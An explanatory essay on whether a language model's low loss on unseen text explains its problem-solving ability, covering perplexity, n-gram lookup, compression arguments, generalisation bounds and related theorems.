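# Loss on unseen text as an explanation of problem solving in language models

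## What the loss measures and how the argument runs

A language model is a computer program that, given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to each thing that could come next. Developers train a neural network to do this by adjusting its internal numbers (the parameters) so that it gives a higher probability to what actually came next in an enormous collection of text. The finished models also predict text well when it played no part in their training, and they can write programs, translate between languages and solve mathematics problems. Many people argue that a model could hardly predict unfamiliar text well without having learned something general about language and the world, and that this knowledge explains why it can solve problems. Whether the inference holds depends first on what the prediction score measures.

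### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A common word has its own token, while a rarer one such as "hippopotamus" takes several. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At every position in a text, the model does next-token prediction by giving each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to one.

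The usual score is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of N tokens it is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(token i | all tokens before it)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual token, averaged over the text. Lower is better. Suppose the model gave the actual tokens in a four-token passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.9 and 0.01. Their losses are 1, 2, 0.15 and 6.64 bits, which total 9.80 bits and average 2.45 bits per token. The last token accounts for about two thirds of the total. Raising its probability to 0.02 would reduce the total by 1 bit, while raising the 0.9 to 1 would reduce it by only 0.15. If the model had given the last token a probability of zero, the loss would be infinite.

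Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. Here it is 2^2.45, or about 5.5, the same as for a model that spreads its probability evenly over five or six options at each token. A model with no information, which assigns equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens, would have a loss of 15.6 bits and a perplexity of 50,000.

Neither number allows a fair comparison between models that cut text into tokens differently, because a model with longer tokens has to predict more text at each go. Researchers get round this by dividing the total number of bits by the length of the text in bytes. If the four tokens above cover 16 bytes, the model scores 0.61 bits per byte. In plain English text one character takes one byte, so bits per byte and bits per character come to the same thing. (Some papers use natural logarithms, whose unit, the nat, is about 1.44 bits, and it is easy to go wrong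 when comparing the two.)

No model can reach a loss of zero on ordinary writing, since most sentences could have gone on in more than one way.

### Text the model has seen and text it has not

A large enough network could reach a low loss on its training text by memorising it. Developers therefore keep some text out of training and measure the model's loss on that text, which is called the held-out loss. The difference between the held-out loss and the loss on the training text is the generalisation gap. A large gap is a sign that the model has memorised details of its training examples.

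The gap between loss on training text and loss on unseen text tends to be small for big models. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, checked this for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The model gave its highest probability to the correct token 57.9% of the time on training passages and 58.0% of the time on held-out ones. Its perplexity was 9.6 on training passages and 12.5 on held-out ones, but the held-out figure had an uncertainty of ±4.4, so the difference is weak evidence of a gap.

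When training goes through the corpus only once, the loss during training should be close to the held-out loss. The training program computes the loss on each batch of text before adjusting the parameters, so the score cannot benefit from the model's having stored that batch. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did not finish one pass over its data. The exceptions are passages that occur several times in the corpus, as web text often does, and sources that the developers repeat on purpose. The closeness of the two losses is therefore unsurprising in a single-pass model, and how low they both are is more interesting.

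Held-out text normally comes from the same sources as the training text, which makes it "in-distribution". A low loss on held-out web pages is evidence that the model will predict other web pages well, but it takes a further argument to conclude that the model will do well on an exam paper or a new kind of puzzle.

Held-out loss measures the base model, which developers have trained only to predict text, in the stage called pretraining. GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 were base models. Today's assistants have also gone through post-training, in which developers train the model further on chosen examples, human preferences, or rewards for correct answers. Most of the impressive problem solving that people want to explain comes from these post-trained models.

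### The argument in four steps

Written out, the inference goes like this:

1. The model's loss is low on text it never saw in training.
2. Stored strings cannot account for this, since most of the unseen text does not occur in the training text.
3. So the model has learned regularities of the process that produced the text.
4. Those regularities carry over to new tasks, and that is why the model can solve problems.

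The word "regularities" covers several kinds of pattern. English spelling is a regularity of the process that produces English text, and so are the habit of writing "in" after "born", the rules of addition, and the fact that a character who died in chapter two does not usually speak in chapter nine. A model that had learned only spelling and stock phrases would satisfy the third step, but nobody would expect it to solve equations. The fourth step needs transferable structure, meaning something learned from the training text that also improves performance on data or tasks from another source. The difficult part of the argument is showing that a model has learned such structure, and showing that it has learned spelling and stock phrases is not enough.

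### How far stored strings go

The step about stored strings is the easiest to check with numbers. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^94 possible strings of 20 tokens (50,000^20). The largest corpus that Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) indexed in *Infini-gram* has 5 trillion tokens, so it contains at most 5 × 10^12 strings of that length. No model could have been trained on more than a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

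This comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, because nearly all of the 10^94 strings are gibberish. Perplexity gives a fairer but still rough count. Llama-2 70B, the largest of a family of models that Meta released in 2023, had a perplexity of 4.65 on held-out text from the Pile. If there are about 4.65 plausible options for each token, a given passage has 4.65^20 plausible continuations of 20 tokens. That is about 2 × 10^13, only about four times the number of tokens in the corpus. At 40 tokens the count is 5 × 10^26, which is again far too many to store. The argument therefore holds only for long strings, and by a much smaller margin than 10^94 suggests.

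Liu and colleagues also measured how much of a new text a corpus already contains. They built an n-gram model, an older kind of language model that predicts the next token by counting what followed the same preceding tokens in a corpus. A 5-gram model looks up the previous four tokens, but theirs has no fixed length. It searches for the whole preceding text, dropping the earliest token each time it finds no match, and then counts what followed the string it found. They tested it on held-out documents from the Pile, with 360 billion tokens of training text to search and overlapping documents filtered out. The typical match was six tokens long. Longer strings usually did not occur in the corpus, so such text could not be predicted by looking up whole passages.

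Even so, the counting model did well. It gave more than half of its probability to the correct next token in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. At more than half of all positions, the matched string had only one continuation in the corpus, and there the model was right 75% of the time. Shlegeris and colleagues found hit rates on held-out Pile text of 58% for GPT-J and 48% for GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different passages, tokens and rules for what counts as a hit. Still, a method with no representation of grammar, arithmetic or what a text is about seems to predict roughly as well as a small neural network. It was good at finishing words, set phrases and names that had already begun, but poor at recalling facts, for instance at producing the first token of a name.

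A count-based model of this type does better on accuracy than it would on loss, because it gives zero probability to any continuation missing from its corpus, and a single such token makes the loss infinite. Liu and colleagues therefore measured loss only after mixing its probabilities with those of neural models. The mixture lowered the perplexity of Llama-2 70B from 4.65 to 4.20, and to 3.95 with a further 1.4 trillion tokens to search. With the larger search, the smaller Llama-2 13B went from 5.43 to 4.42, so consulting a table of strings let it beat the 70B model alone, which is five times its size, on held-out text. This makes it hard to infer understanding from a low loss. In preliminary tests, the mixture did not improve open-ended writing and may have harmed it, since the table sometimes supplied a wholly irrelevant token that derailed the rest of the text.

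The experiment shows that two systems can have similar losses for quite different reasons, although an ordinary neural network has no such table attached. The numbers rule out lookup of whole passages as an explanation of low held-out loss, but shallow statistics could still explain much of it. The argument therefore has to rest on how low the loss is and which tokens the improvement comes from.

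### The detective novel

The advocates of the argument know this, and their best examples concern tokens that shallow statistics should get wrong. The best known comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and at the time its chief scientist. He gave it in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever asks Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces that he will reveal who committed the crime, "and that person's name is". The task is to predict the next word. Sutskever says that to get better and better at this prediction, a model has to understand the book better and better.

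In the same conversation, he made the general claim that a network that predicts text accurately learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) also reports this claim. He regards text as a projection of the world. This is the strong form of the third step. He also has a mathematical version, stated in terms of data compression. As early evidence, he cited a small network that OpenAI had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the review was favourable, though no one had trained the network on that distinction.

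Naming the culprit in the detective novel is a good example of a prediction that takes more than phrase-matching, but a weaker example of what a low loss implies. Suppose the book has 130,000 tokens and eight suspects. A model that guesses evenly among the suspects has a loss of 3 bits on the culprit's name, and one that knows the culprit has a loss of zero. Averaged over the book, that difference is about 0.00002 bits per token. Following the plot would also help with other tokens, so the true difference is larger, but the average loss doesn't show how much of it comes from following the plot. A model could also gain some of the 3 bits without following the plot, because detective novelists like an unlikely culprit and the training corpus may well include a plot summary if the novel has been published.

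Sutskever has since become more guarded about how broadly models can apply what they learn. In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and that it is very hard to understand how a model relies on its pretraining data. He did not take back the claim about representations, but the remark goes against a simple reading of the fourth step, that a model can use whatever it learns from text for any task.

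### The last fractions of a bit

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen made a more careful case, since he started from the loss and asked what a model learns with each reduction. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), he follows a model that predicts text character by character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter and the space occur lowers this to around 5. Learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to occur together lowers it below 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. He says n-gram models start to fall behind at this point because they cannot keep track of things like an open bracket or quotation mark.

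From there the gains get tiny while the skills behind them get more impressive. Gwern's example is a sentence saying that Janelle ate some ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that doesn't understand gendered pronouns and picks "he" or "she" at random loses one bit on the pronoun, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Remembering ten sentences later whether someone is alive or dead lowers the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Gwern put human performance near 0.7 bits per character, more than 0.4 below the models of the time, and attributed that gap to everything the models lacked, such as an understanding of causality, logic and other people's motives.

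He also described how a network might go from memorizing sums to learning addition. A short list of sums is simpler than a procedure for addition, so the network learns the list first. But a corpus the size of the internet contains more sums than any list could hold (there are ten billion ordered pairs of numbers below 100,000), and past some point the procedure is the simpler way to predict them all. This supplies the step between "not stored strings" and "regularities of the process" that the four-step argument leaves out. However, it is a hypothesis about training, and it holds only where the corpus has enough examples and the network finds the procedure.

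By his arithmetic, mastering pronouns lowers the loss by 0.014 bits per character, but a drop of that size could also have another cause. Even the smaller version of the lookup table in the experiment by Liu and colleagues lowered the loss of Llama-2 70B by about 0.15 bits per token. At three or four characters to a token, this is 0.04 or 0.05 bits per character, around three times his figure for pronouns, and it came from matching strings. Deep skills do lower the loss a little, but a small drop in loss does not show that a model has acquired them.

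Gwern saw much of this himself. He wrote that the argument had never convinced him and felt like a magic trick. A model might need more text than exists, or might go on using its capacity for surface patterns and literal facts indefinitely. GPT-3 changed his mind because it could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. That was a reasonable response, but it means that task performance persuaded him when the loss had not, even though the loss was supposed to explain that performance.

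The human benchmark also looks weak, because even small models have predicted tokens better than people. Shlegeris and colleagues had 60 people make 18,530 guesses at the next token of web pages. The participants were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. The tiny GPT-Neo-125M beat every participant. People who had spent about five hours guessing did no better than the rest. Because people cannot state a probability for each of 50,000 possible tokens, a second experiment asked them which of two candidate tokens was the real one and at what odds, and estimated a human perplexity from the answers. It used only 120 passages, and people again did worse than fairly small models. Part of the gap probably comes from the odd way tokens divide words, since it narrowed considerably when the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words.

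These models were far worse than people at almost everything else one does with text. Human-level average prediction, at least at the level of tokens, is therefore not the threshold Gwern had in mind, and models passed it long before they could reason through a problem. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) similarly notes that a model can beat people at prediction and still plan poorly, and that its advantage may come partly from broader general knowledge. A defender of Gwern can answer that models do better on the thousands of tokens where it helps to know the frequency of rare names, while people do better on the few where it helps to think. That seems right, but it implies that average prediction is a poor measure of thinking.

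### Whether the writers' ability sets a limit

Predicting a text can take more ability than writing it, so the training task does not stop rewarding improvement once a model reaches human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made this point in *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (2023), in reply to the worry that a model trained on human text could at best become as good as the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists a number, followed by the two primes whose product it is. Whoever wrote the page chose the primes and only had to multiply them. A model predicting the page sees the product first and has to factor it, which no one can do when the primes are large enough. If the primes have a hundred digits each, a model that cannot factor the product incurs a loss of more than 300 bits on the first prime. Similarly, the results section of a scientific paper reports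 findings that the researchers themselves could not have predicted.

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a friendlier example. A student asks a physics professor a question, the professor thinks in silence, and the answer goes into the transcript. To predict such an answer the first time it appeared anywhere, an AI would need to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. In March 2023, Sutskever made his own version of the argument to Patel, saying that a model that has learned why people act as they do might work out what a person with much greater insight would do, even if no such person exists.

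The main objection came from a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, who granted that the task has no upper limit but denied that this tells us what a given model will learn. The commenter pointed out that the human "loss function" makes some people try to predict lottery numbers, yet the difficulty of the lottery tells us almost nothing about those people's abilities. A network has limited capacity and learns the improvements that are easiest to make. Factoring large primes and predicting a particular writer's random slips are not easy improvements, so a network that used its capacity sensibly would learn neither. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to refute the claim that training on human text must limit a model to human ability. The commenter agreed that this claim is wrong but still found parts of his reasoning invalid.

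The objection seems to me correct, and it applies well beyond this one post.

The examples of the professor, the primes and the detective all have the form "if a model predicted this token reliably, it would need a certain ability". Each conditional is plausible, but none of them implies that a model with a low average loss does predict that token reliably, which only measurement can show.

### Which step each kind of evidence tests

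Theorems about generalisation and compression address the inference from the first step to the third, which depends on how much a low loss on unseen text guarantees about what a model has learned. Comparisons of loss and test scores across many models bear on the fourth step, because they show whether models that predict text better also solve problems better.

Experiments in small artificial worlds are the best test of the third step, because the researchers wrote the rules that generate the text and can check whether a network has learned those rules or a set of shortcuts that happen to work. Interpretability researchers, who examine the internal workings of trained networks, try to answer the same question about models of real text, where no one has a list of the rules.

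Other researchers trace a model's answers back to its training data, or change the numbers in a familiar problem and see whether the model still solves it. They are testing the step about stored strings again, now for solutions to problems, where a single remembered answer can weaken the argument far more than it could in a page of ordinary prose. Studies of post-training test the causal claim in the fourth step ("that is why"). If a base model hardly ever solves a problem and its post-trained successor usually does, prediction may still have supplied the ability and later training only made it dependable, or later training may have supplied something new.

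## What mathematical results establish about prediction on unseen text

Researchers can measure how well a finished model predicts unseen text by testing it on a large enough sample. Theorems called generalisation bounds instead set an upper limit on the loss on new text, using only the loss on the training text and the size of the model. They therefore offer a reason why a model should keep predicting well outside its training text, and they give the most direct mathematical support for the claim that low loss comes from regularities rather than stored strings.

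### A ceiling from training loss and model size

The simplest bound of this kind, leaving out one small term, is

loss on new text ≤ loss on training text + Δ × √((C × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

Here C is the size of the compressed model in bits, m is the number of data points in the training set, Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest loss a data point can have, and δ is the accepted risk that the inequality fails. The penalty grows with the compressed model's size and shrinks as the training set grows.

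The proof starts with a single model chosen before anyone has seen the data. If the data points are independent, the probability that the model's average loss on them is too low by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²/Δ²). But training chooses a model after seeing the data, from a huge number of candidates, and some will look good by luck. The proof therefore sets a limit on the probability of this error for each candidate, with the limits adding up to at most δ. A model that takes C bits to write down gets a limit of about δ × 2^(−C). Setting the bound equal to that limit and solving for t gives the penalty. Intuitively, a small model can't store a large corpus, so if its training loss is low, it must have found patterns in the text.

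Suppose, with invented but realistic numbers, that a model has 7 billion parameters stored at 2 bits each, or 1.4 × 10^10 bits in total, along with 2 × 10^12 tokens of training text and a loss range of 15 bits. Suppose also that the tokens are independent, which they are not. The fraction under the root is about 0.0024, its root is 0.049, and the penalty is 0.74 bits. A training loss of 2.5 bits would then guarantee a loss of at most about 3.2 bits on new text.

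The penalty depends heavily on how precisely the parameters are stored and what counts as a data point. Storing each parameter at 16 bits raises the penalty to 2.1 bits. Treating documents of 1,000 tokens as the data points, instead of single tokens, leaves a thousand times fewer data points and raises the original penalty to 23 bits. Random guessing has a loss of only 15.6 bits, so a ceiling above 23 bits is uninformative, and researchers call such a bound vacuous.

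### What the published bounds cover

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) published the first non-vacuous bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They counted whole documents as data points, because documents can be independent samples while neighbouring tokens cannot. They bounded the expected loss per token on a new document from the same source. The loss on a token has no upper limit, so they capped it by mixing a small, equal probability for every token into the model's predictions.

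With so few data points, they needed a model that took very little space to store, so they trained versions of GPT-2 in which only a limited set of numbers could vary and stored those numbers at low precision. The best version of the 124-million-parameter model had a guaranteed loss of at most 12.12 bits, against 15.62 for random guessing. Its measured loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. An ordinary GPT-2 of the same size had a measured loss of only 4.35 bits, but its guaranteed maximum was 70.76 bits. Because that is far worse than random guessing, the theorem gave a useful guarantee only for the weaker model.

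Lotfi and colleagues describe their results as mathematical proof that language models can generalise beyond their training samples. That is right if generalising means beating random guessing on new documents, which a model can do without learning any grammar. In one of their experiments, they shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, so that a model could learn which tokens tend to appear together but nothing about their order. The bound on the loss got worse but stayed below the loss from random guessing.

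The same group made the guarantee much stronger by changing what it covers. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted each token as a data point and, instead of assuming independence, used a theorem about sequences in which each item may depend on earlier ones. Their theorem bounds the average loss on next tokens drawn afresh from the source at every position in the training text, with the preceding text kept fixed. They state that it does not cover text with new preceding contexts, but add that the guarantee is still not trivial because many contexts allow a wide range of next tokens, especially at the start of a sentence.

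This made it possible to bound the loss of models in actual use. For Llama-2 stored at 2 bits per parameter, with 1.2 trillion tokens of text, the loss was guaranteed to be at most 4.28 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model, 4.51 for the 13-billion and 6.39 for the 70-billion. Random guessing would have a loss of 14.97 bits. Bigger models in this family had lower training losses, but the largest has the weakest guarantee because the added penalty for its size outweighs the improvement in its predictions.

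For comparison, the researchers computed the same bound for Markov chains, which are n-gram models with a fixed length. They also trained versions of GPT-2 with equally short contexts.

| Preceding tokens visible | Bound for GPT-2 (bits) | Bound for a Markov chain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| 1,024 | 7.6 | not computed |

A table of which token follows which gets a bound of 10.5 bits, far below the loss from random guessing. The heavily compressed GPT-2 from the earlier paper gets 10.49 bits by the same measure. The better models clearly beat any such table, and tables covering longer sequences do badly because they have to store so many counts. But increasing GPT-2's context from four tokens to 1,024 improved its bound by only 0.3 bits, so nearly all of the guarantee could come from short phrases.

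An experiment with number sequences gives some direct support for the link between compression and patterns. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on sequences generated by short formulas and on random sequences of the same numbers, then stored the parameters at lower and lower precision. The models lost the ability to reproduce the random sequences much faster than the formula-generated ones. This fits the idea that a small model has to rely on rules, though the bounds cannot show which rules a model of English has learned.

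### Why prediction and compression are equivalent

A model that predicts text can also compress it, and the size of the compressed file follows from the loss. The standard method, arithmetic coding, begins with the interval from 0 to 1. The coder divides this interval into one slice for each possible first token, in proportion to the model's probabilities, and keeps the slice for the token that actually occurs. It then divides that slice in the same way for the second token, and continues until the text ends. Finally, it writes down a binary number that falls inside the last slice, which takes more digits when the slice is narrower.

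The width of the last slice is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens. For the four-token passage, the width is 0.001125. Its negative base-2 logarithm is 9.80 bits, which equals the total loss, and rounding brings the code to 11 bits. In a long text the rounding hardly matters, so the length of the file is practically the total loss. Anyone with the file and the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text.

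A compressor can also be used as a predictor. A continuation that makes a compressed file one bit longer gets twice the probability of one that makes it two bits longer. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used this to turn gzip, an ordinary file compressor, into a program that continues pictures. Its continuations were much noisier than those of a large language model, and neither set was coherent. They note that there is no strong theoretical guarantee that a good compressor will generate good samples, because small errors accumulate as a program builds on its own output.

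How well a language model compresses text is its loss in different units, so good compression is not additional evidence of what the model has learned. The reason to translate the question into compression is that there is a theory of the best possible compressor.

### Sutskever's argument from the best possible compressor

That theory starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given file. Suppose one file contains sums written in digits and another contains sums written in words. The shortest program that prints both needs the rules of addition only once, so it is shorter than the two separate programs put together. Up to small terms,

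K(X and Y) = K(X) + K(Y given X)

where K(Y given X) is the length of the shortest program that prints Y when it has X to work from. The more X helps with Y, the smaller this is. By contrast, gzip looks for repeated strings and would find hardly any shared by the two files, so it would gain almost nothing from compressing them together.

Ilya Sutskever presented an argument of this kind in a lecture at the Simons Institute in Berkeley in August 2023. He considered a huge body of text, X, and the data for a task of interest, Y. The best possible compressor of X and Y together must use everything in X that helps compress Y, because otherwise a better compressor would exist. He then argued that training a large network approximates this ideal, because the network's parameters amount to a program and training searches for parameters that predict all the data well.

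The mathematics of the ideal case is sound and gives the fourth step of the inference (that regularities carry over to new tasks) a better basis than intuition. One example is the Solomonoff predictor, which averages the predictions of every possible computer program and gives more weight to shorter ones. A program that takes 10,000 bits to write gets a weight of 2^(−10,000), so the Solomonoff predictor's total loss can exceed that program's by at most 10,000 bits, however long the text is. If a reasonably short program predicts sums by adding, the Solomonoff predictor will do practically as well on a large corpus.

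Hector Zenil, who works on algorithmic information theory, objects that a low log-loss does not make a model a Solomonoff predictor, and the definitions support him. The Solomonoff predictor has its guarantee because it includes every program, and no computer can run it. A trained network is a single predictor found by gradual adjustment, and a low average loss does not show that its total loss comes within 10,000 bits of that of a program that can add. The network may have lowered its loss in other ways without learning to add.

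Pseudorandom numbers show how much worse a practical predictor can be than the ideal one. A good generator turns a short secret number into a long string that looks random. The shortest program for the string is tiny, since it needs only the generator and the secret number. But *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if such generators exist, as most of cryptography assumes, the string is almost entirely noise to any predictor with a realistic amount of computing time. Unlike the ideal compressor, a practical one exploits only the structure that it happens to find and has enough computing time to use.

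Sutskever's argument supports only the weaker claim that when two kinds of data share something, training favors learning it once, because that can lower the network's loss on both. It is reasonable to expect this to happen often, but experiments have to determine how often it happens and with which kinds of structure.

### A text model on images and sound

Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind had trained on web text, books and code, to compress other kinds of data. They tested it on recorded speech and small greyscale patches of photographs, both cut into 2,048-byte pieces. They report compressed sizes of 48.0% of the original for the images and 21.0% for the speech in their results table, but 43.4% and 16.4% in their abstract. By either set of figures, Chinchilla compressed the images more than PNG, an image format (58.5%), and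 the speech more than FLAC, an audio format (30.3%).

This result is evidence of transferable structure, because Chinchilla had almost certainly never seen such data. The researchers attribute it to in-context learning, a trained model's ability to adapt to its input without changing its parameters. Chinchilla's compression improved as it read further into each piece, which fits that explanation. The model therefore probably applied a general skill at picking up local regularities, such as neighbouring values being similar. That skill is useful, but it falls far short of recognising what a photograph shows, and even further short of solving an equation.

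In the same study, the researchers trained three small models on Wikipedia text alone. The largest, with 3.2 million parameters, compressed a bigger sample of Wikipedia to 17.0% of its size, compared with 32.3% for gzip. Its output was 215.8% of the original size for images and 228.2% for speech. It had a lower loss on Wikipedia than the other two models but predicted images and speech worse than both, presumably because its extra capacity went into details of Wikipedia.

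All these figures exclude the size of the model. Decompressing the files requires Chinchilla, whose 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, compared with 1 gigabyte of data. If the model counts as part of the compressed file, the compressed images take up 14,048% of their original size. Kolmogorov complexity includes the length of the program, so by that standard Chinchilla compresses a single gigabyte very badly.

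This objection is weaker than it looks because the model's size matters less as the data grows. Delétang and colleagues estimate that models like this would need terabytes of data before their better compression made up for their size. Another method, prequential coding, avoids sending the parameters. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network, and the sender encodes each batch of text before both train on it. The receiver can then rebuild the model from the encoded text and a short training script. The size of the encoded text is the sum of the losses during training, so a large model that has a low loss through most of a single pass over its corpus has compressed that corpus. The general point about compression holds, but it concerns only the total loss, which can be low for many different reasons.

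### Passages of many tokens

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a model with a low loss on each next token must also stay coherent over whole passages.

One theorem concerns tests that look at the beginning of a document and the k tokens after it, and return yes or no. A test could check whether the brackets match or whether a calculation is correct. Its advantage is the difference between how often it returns yes for the model's continuations and for the real ones, averaged over positions in real documents. The theorem applies to recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. If one picks a suitable network size and minimises the next-token loss, no test below a chosen size will have more than a chosen advantage. The required network size depends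 on k and test size, but not on document length.

The proof turns any successful test into a better predictor. Suppose a model writes wrong sums 10 percentage points more often than the real text does, and a small network can check sums. A slightly larger model could then check possible continuations and lower the probability of the ones that fail. This reduces the loss by at least a²/4k per token, where a is the advantage. So if enlarging the network a little no longer lowers the loss by that much, no such test can exist. The people training the network don't need to know what the tests are.

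With an advantage of 0.1 and passages of 100 tokens, the reduction is 0.000025 nats per token, or about 0.00004 bits. This makes precise Gwern Branwen's point that the most impressive skills lie in the last tiny fractions of a bit. Training has to bring the loss this close to its minimum before the theorem guarantees anything about those skills.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. It applies to recurrent networks, but nearly all current language models are transformers. It also assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible within limits on size and running time, which ordinary training does not guarantee. It does not establish how much training text is needed. The network can be fairly small, but its running time may grow exponentially. For passages of 100 tokens and an advantage of 0.1, the upper bound on the number of steps has over 300,000 digits when its unspecified constants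 are set to 1.

Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some kinds of text. Their example, which Eliezer Yudkowsky also used, is a number followed by its prime factors. Checking the factors is easy, so a small test can detect when a model gets them wrong. The theorem therefore guarantees a network that gets them right, but that network may take longer than the age of the universe to do so. This result supports Yudkowsky's view of how much the training task can demand, while the network's running time supports his critics' view of what real models will learn. Cao and Vempala expect that much faster networks are possible for text with more convenient structure.

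Yuhang Liu and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, study the internal representations of such a model. They assume that hidden variables such as topic or tense, each with a limited number of values, generate the text. They call these variables concepts. They also assume that the model has matched the next-token probabilities of this process and that the tokens vary enough to tell the concepts apart. Under these conditions, the model's internal representation of a text is approximately the logarithm of the probability of each concept given that text, up to an invertible linear transformation. A simple linear calculation could then recover the concepts. This would be a strong version of the third step, but experiments would need to test whether concepts of this kind generate real English and whether a real model's predictions match that process.

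### What an average can hide

Even a model with a nearly perfect average could be very bad at something. This follows from a standard identity, which Cao and Vempala use in their proof:

loss = entropy of the text + excess loss

The entropy is the unpredictability that remains for someone who knows the true probability of every next token. The excess is the additional loss from the model's probabilities differing from the true ones. In any context the expected excess is at least zero, because no other probabilities give a lower loss on average than the true ones.

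Now suppose that a certain domain, say worked solutions to mathematics problems, makes up a share w of the tokens. The average excess over all text is w times the excess in that domain, plus (1 − w) times the excess everywhere else. Since the second part cannot be negative,

excess in the domain ≤ average excess / w

If a model's average loss is 0.01 bits per token above the minimum and mathematics makes up 0.1% of the text, the excess on mathematics can be as high as 0.01 / 0.001 = 10 bits per token. With an excess of 10 bits, the model typically gives the right token about a thousandth of the probability it should. Random guessing among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 15.6 bits, so such a model would be nearly useless at mathematics even though its average loss was close to the minimum. For a domain that makes up 10% of the text, the excess can be at most 0.1 bits per token.

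Real models are probably a good deal further from perfect than this. Nobody knows the entropy of ordinary text, so nobody can measure how far a model's loss exceeds it, but an improvement by another predictor gives a minimum for that excess. When Liu and colleagues added their table of strings to Llama-2 70B, its loss on held-out text fell by up to 0.24 bits per token, so its excess must have been at least that large. If an average excess of 0.24 bits all came from a domain with 1% of the tokens, the excess there would be 24 bits per token, which is too large to be a useful limit.

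The theorem about long passages has the same gap, because a test's advantage is also an average over all text. If 0.1% of a corpus is mathematics, a test that flags only mathematics cannot have an advantage above 0.001. A model that got every calculation wrong would still pass such a test if the threshold were 0.01.

Small errors also add up over a passage. Cao and Vempala give an upper limit on the advantage any test can have against a model with a known excess. For an excess of 0.01 bits per token, the limit is 6 percentage points for a test on one token and 59 for a test on 100. A real model may do much better than these limits, but a near-perfect average loss per token does not guarantee that a page-long solution will be coherent.

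A model with a low average loss may still be good at rare subjects, because a network may well use what it learns from common text in rare text, as Sutskever expects. The calculation shows only that we cannot determine from the average loss whether it does. Researchers can measure the loss on mathematics separately, but that average has the same limitation, because most tokens of a worked solution are routine and its correctness depends on a few. Solving a mathematical problem depends on coverage, meaning whether good answers have enough probability for someone to find them by sampling, and two models with the same average loss can differ in coverage.

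If a kind of task does not occur in the training text, w is zero and the inequality gives no limit. The generalisation bounds and the theorem about passages do not cover this case either, because both concern text from the same source as the training text.

### Measuring structure instead of loss

Finzi and colleagues argue that loss is the wrong quantity for studying transfer. The loss that remains after training measures how unpredictable the text still is to the model, not how much the model had to learn to reach that loss. Two models with the same final loss on different corpora may have learned very different amounts. In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure of the amount learned, called epiplexity (short for epistemic complexity).

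The definition takes a dataset and a limit on computing time. Among all programs that can predict the data within the limit, it picks the one that minimises

length of the program + expected length of the data when compressed with it

The epiplexity is the length of the chosen program. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, meaning the part of the data that looks random to anyone with that much computing time. A string of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program helps predict it. A string that repeats 01 endlessly has little of either. A dataset with high epiplexity needs a long program to predict it well, and the hope is that parts of that program will be useful for other tasks.

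No one can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method takes the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. If a network trains on a billion tokens and its loss averages 0.5 bits above its final value, the estimate is 500 million bits, or about 60 megabytes. This method assumes that the batches come from the same source throughout, and part of its justification is heuristic. A more rigorous method, which trains a second network to follow the first, usually gives an estimate several times smaller, but the two methods tend to rank datasets in the same way.

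Finzi and colleagues also examined how predicting a text can take more than writing it. They quoted an earlier version of Sutskever's detective novel example and reproduced the difference between author and reader in an artificial setting. A program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities, and the network received the table with some entries removed. The best prediction requires using the remaining entries and estimating the missing ones from the sequence so far. The network's final loss matched that of a predictor that does both, although the generating program never does any estimating. So a network trained only to predict can learn a method that the process that generated its data never used. In a harder version, where the network had to infer hidden bits of a scrambled pattern, the computing power it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits.

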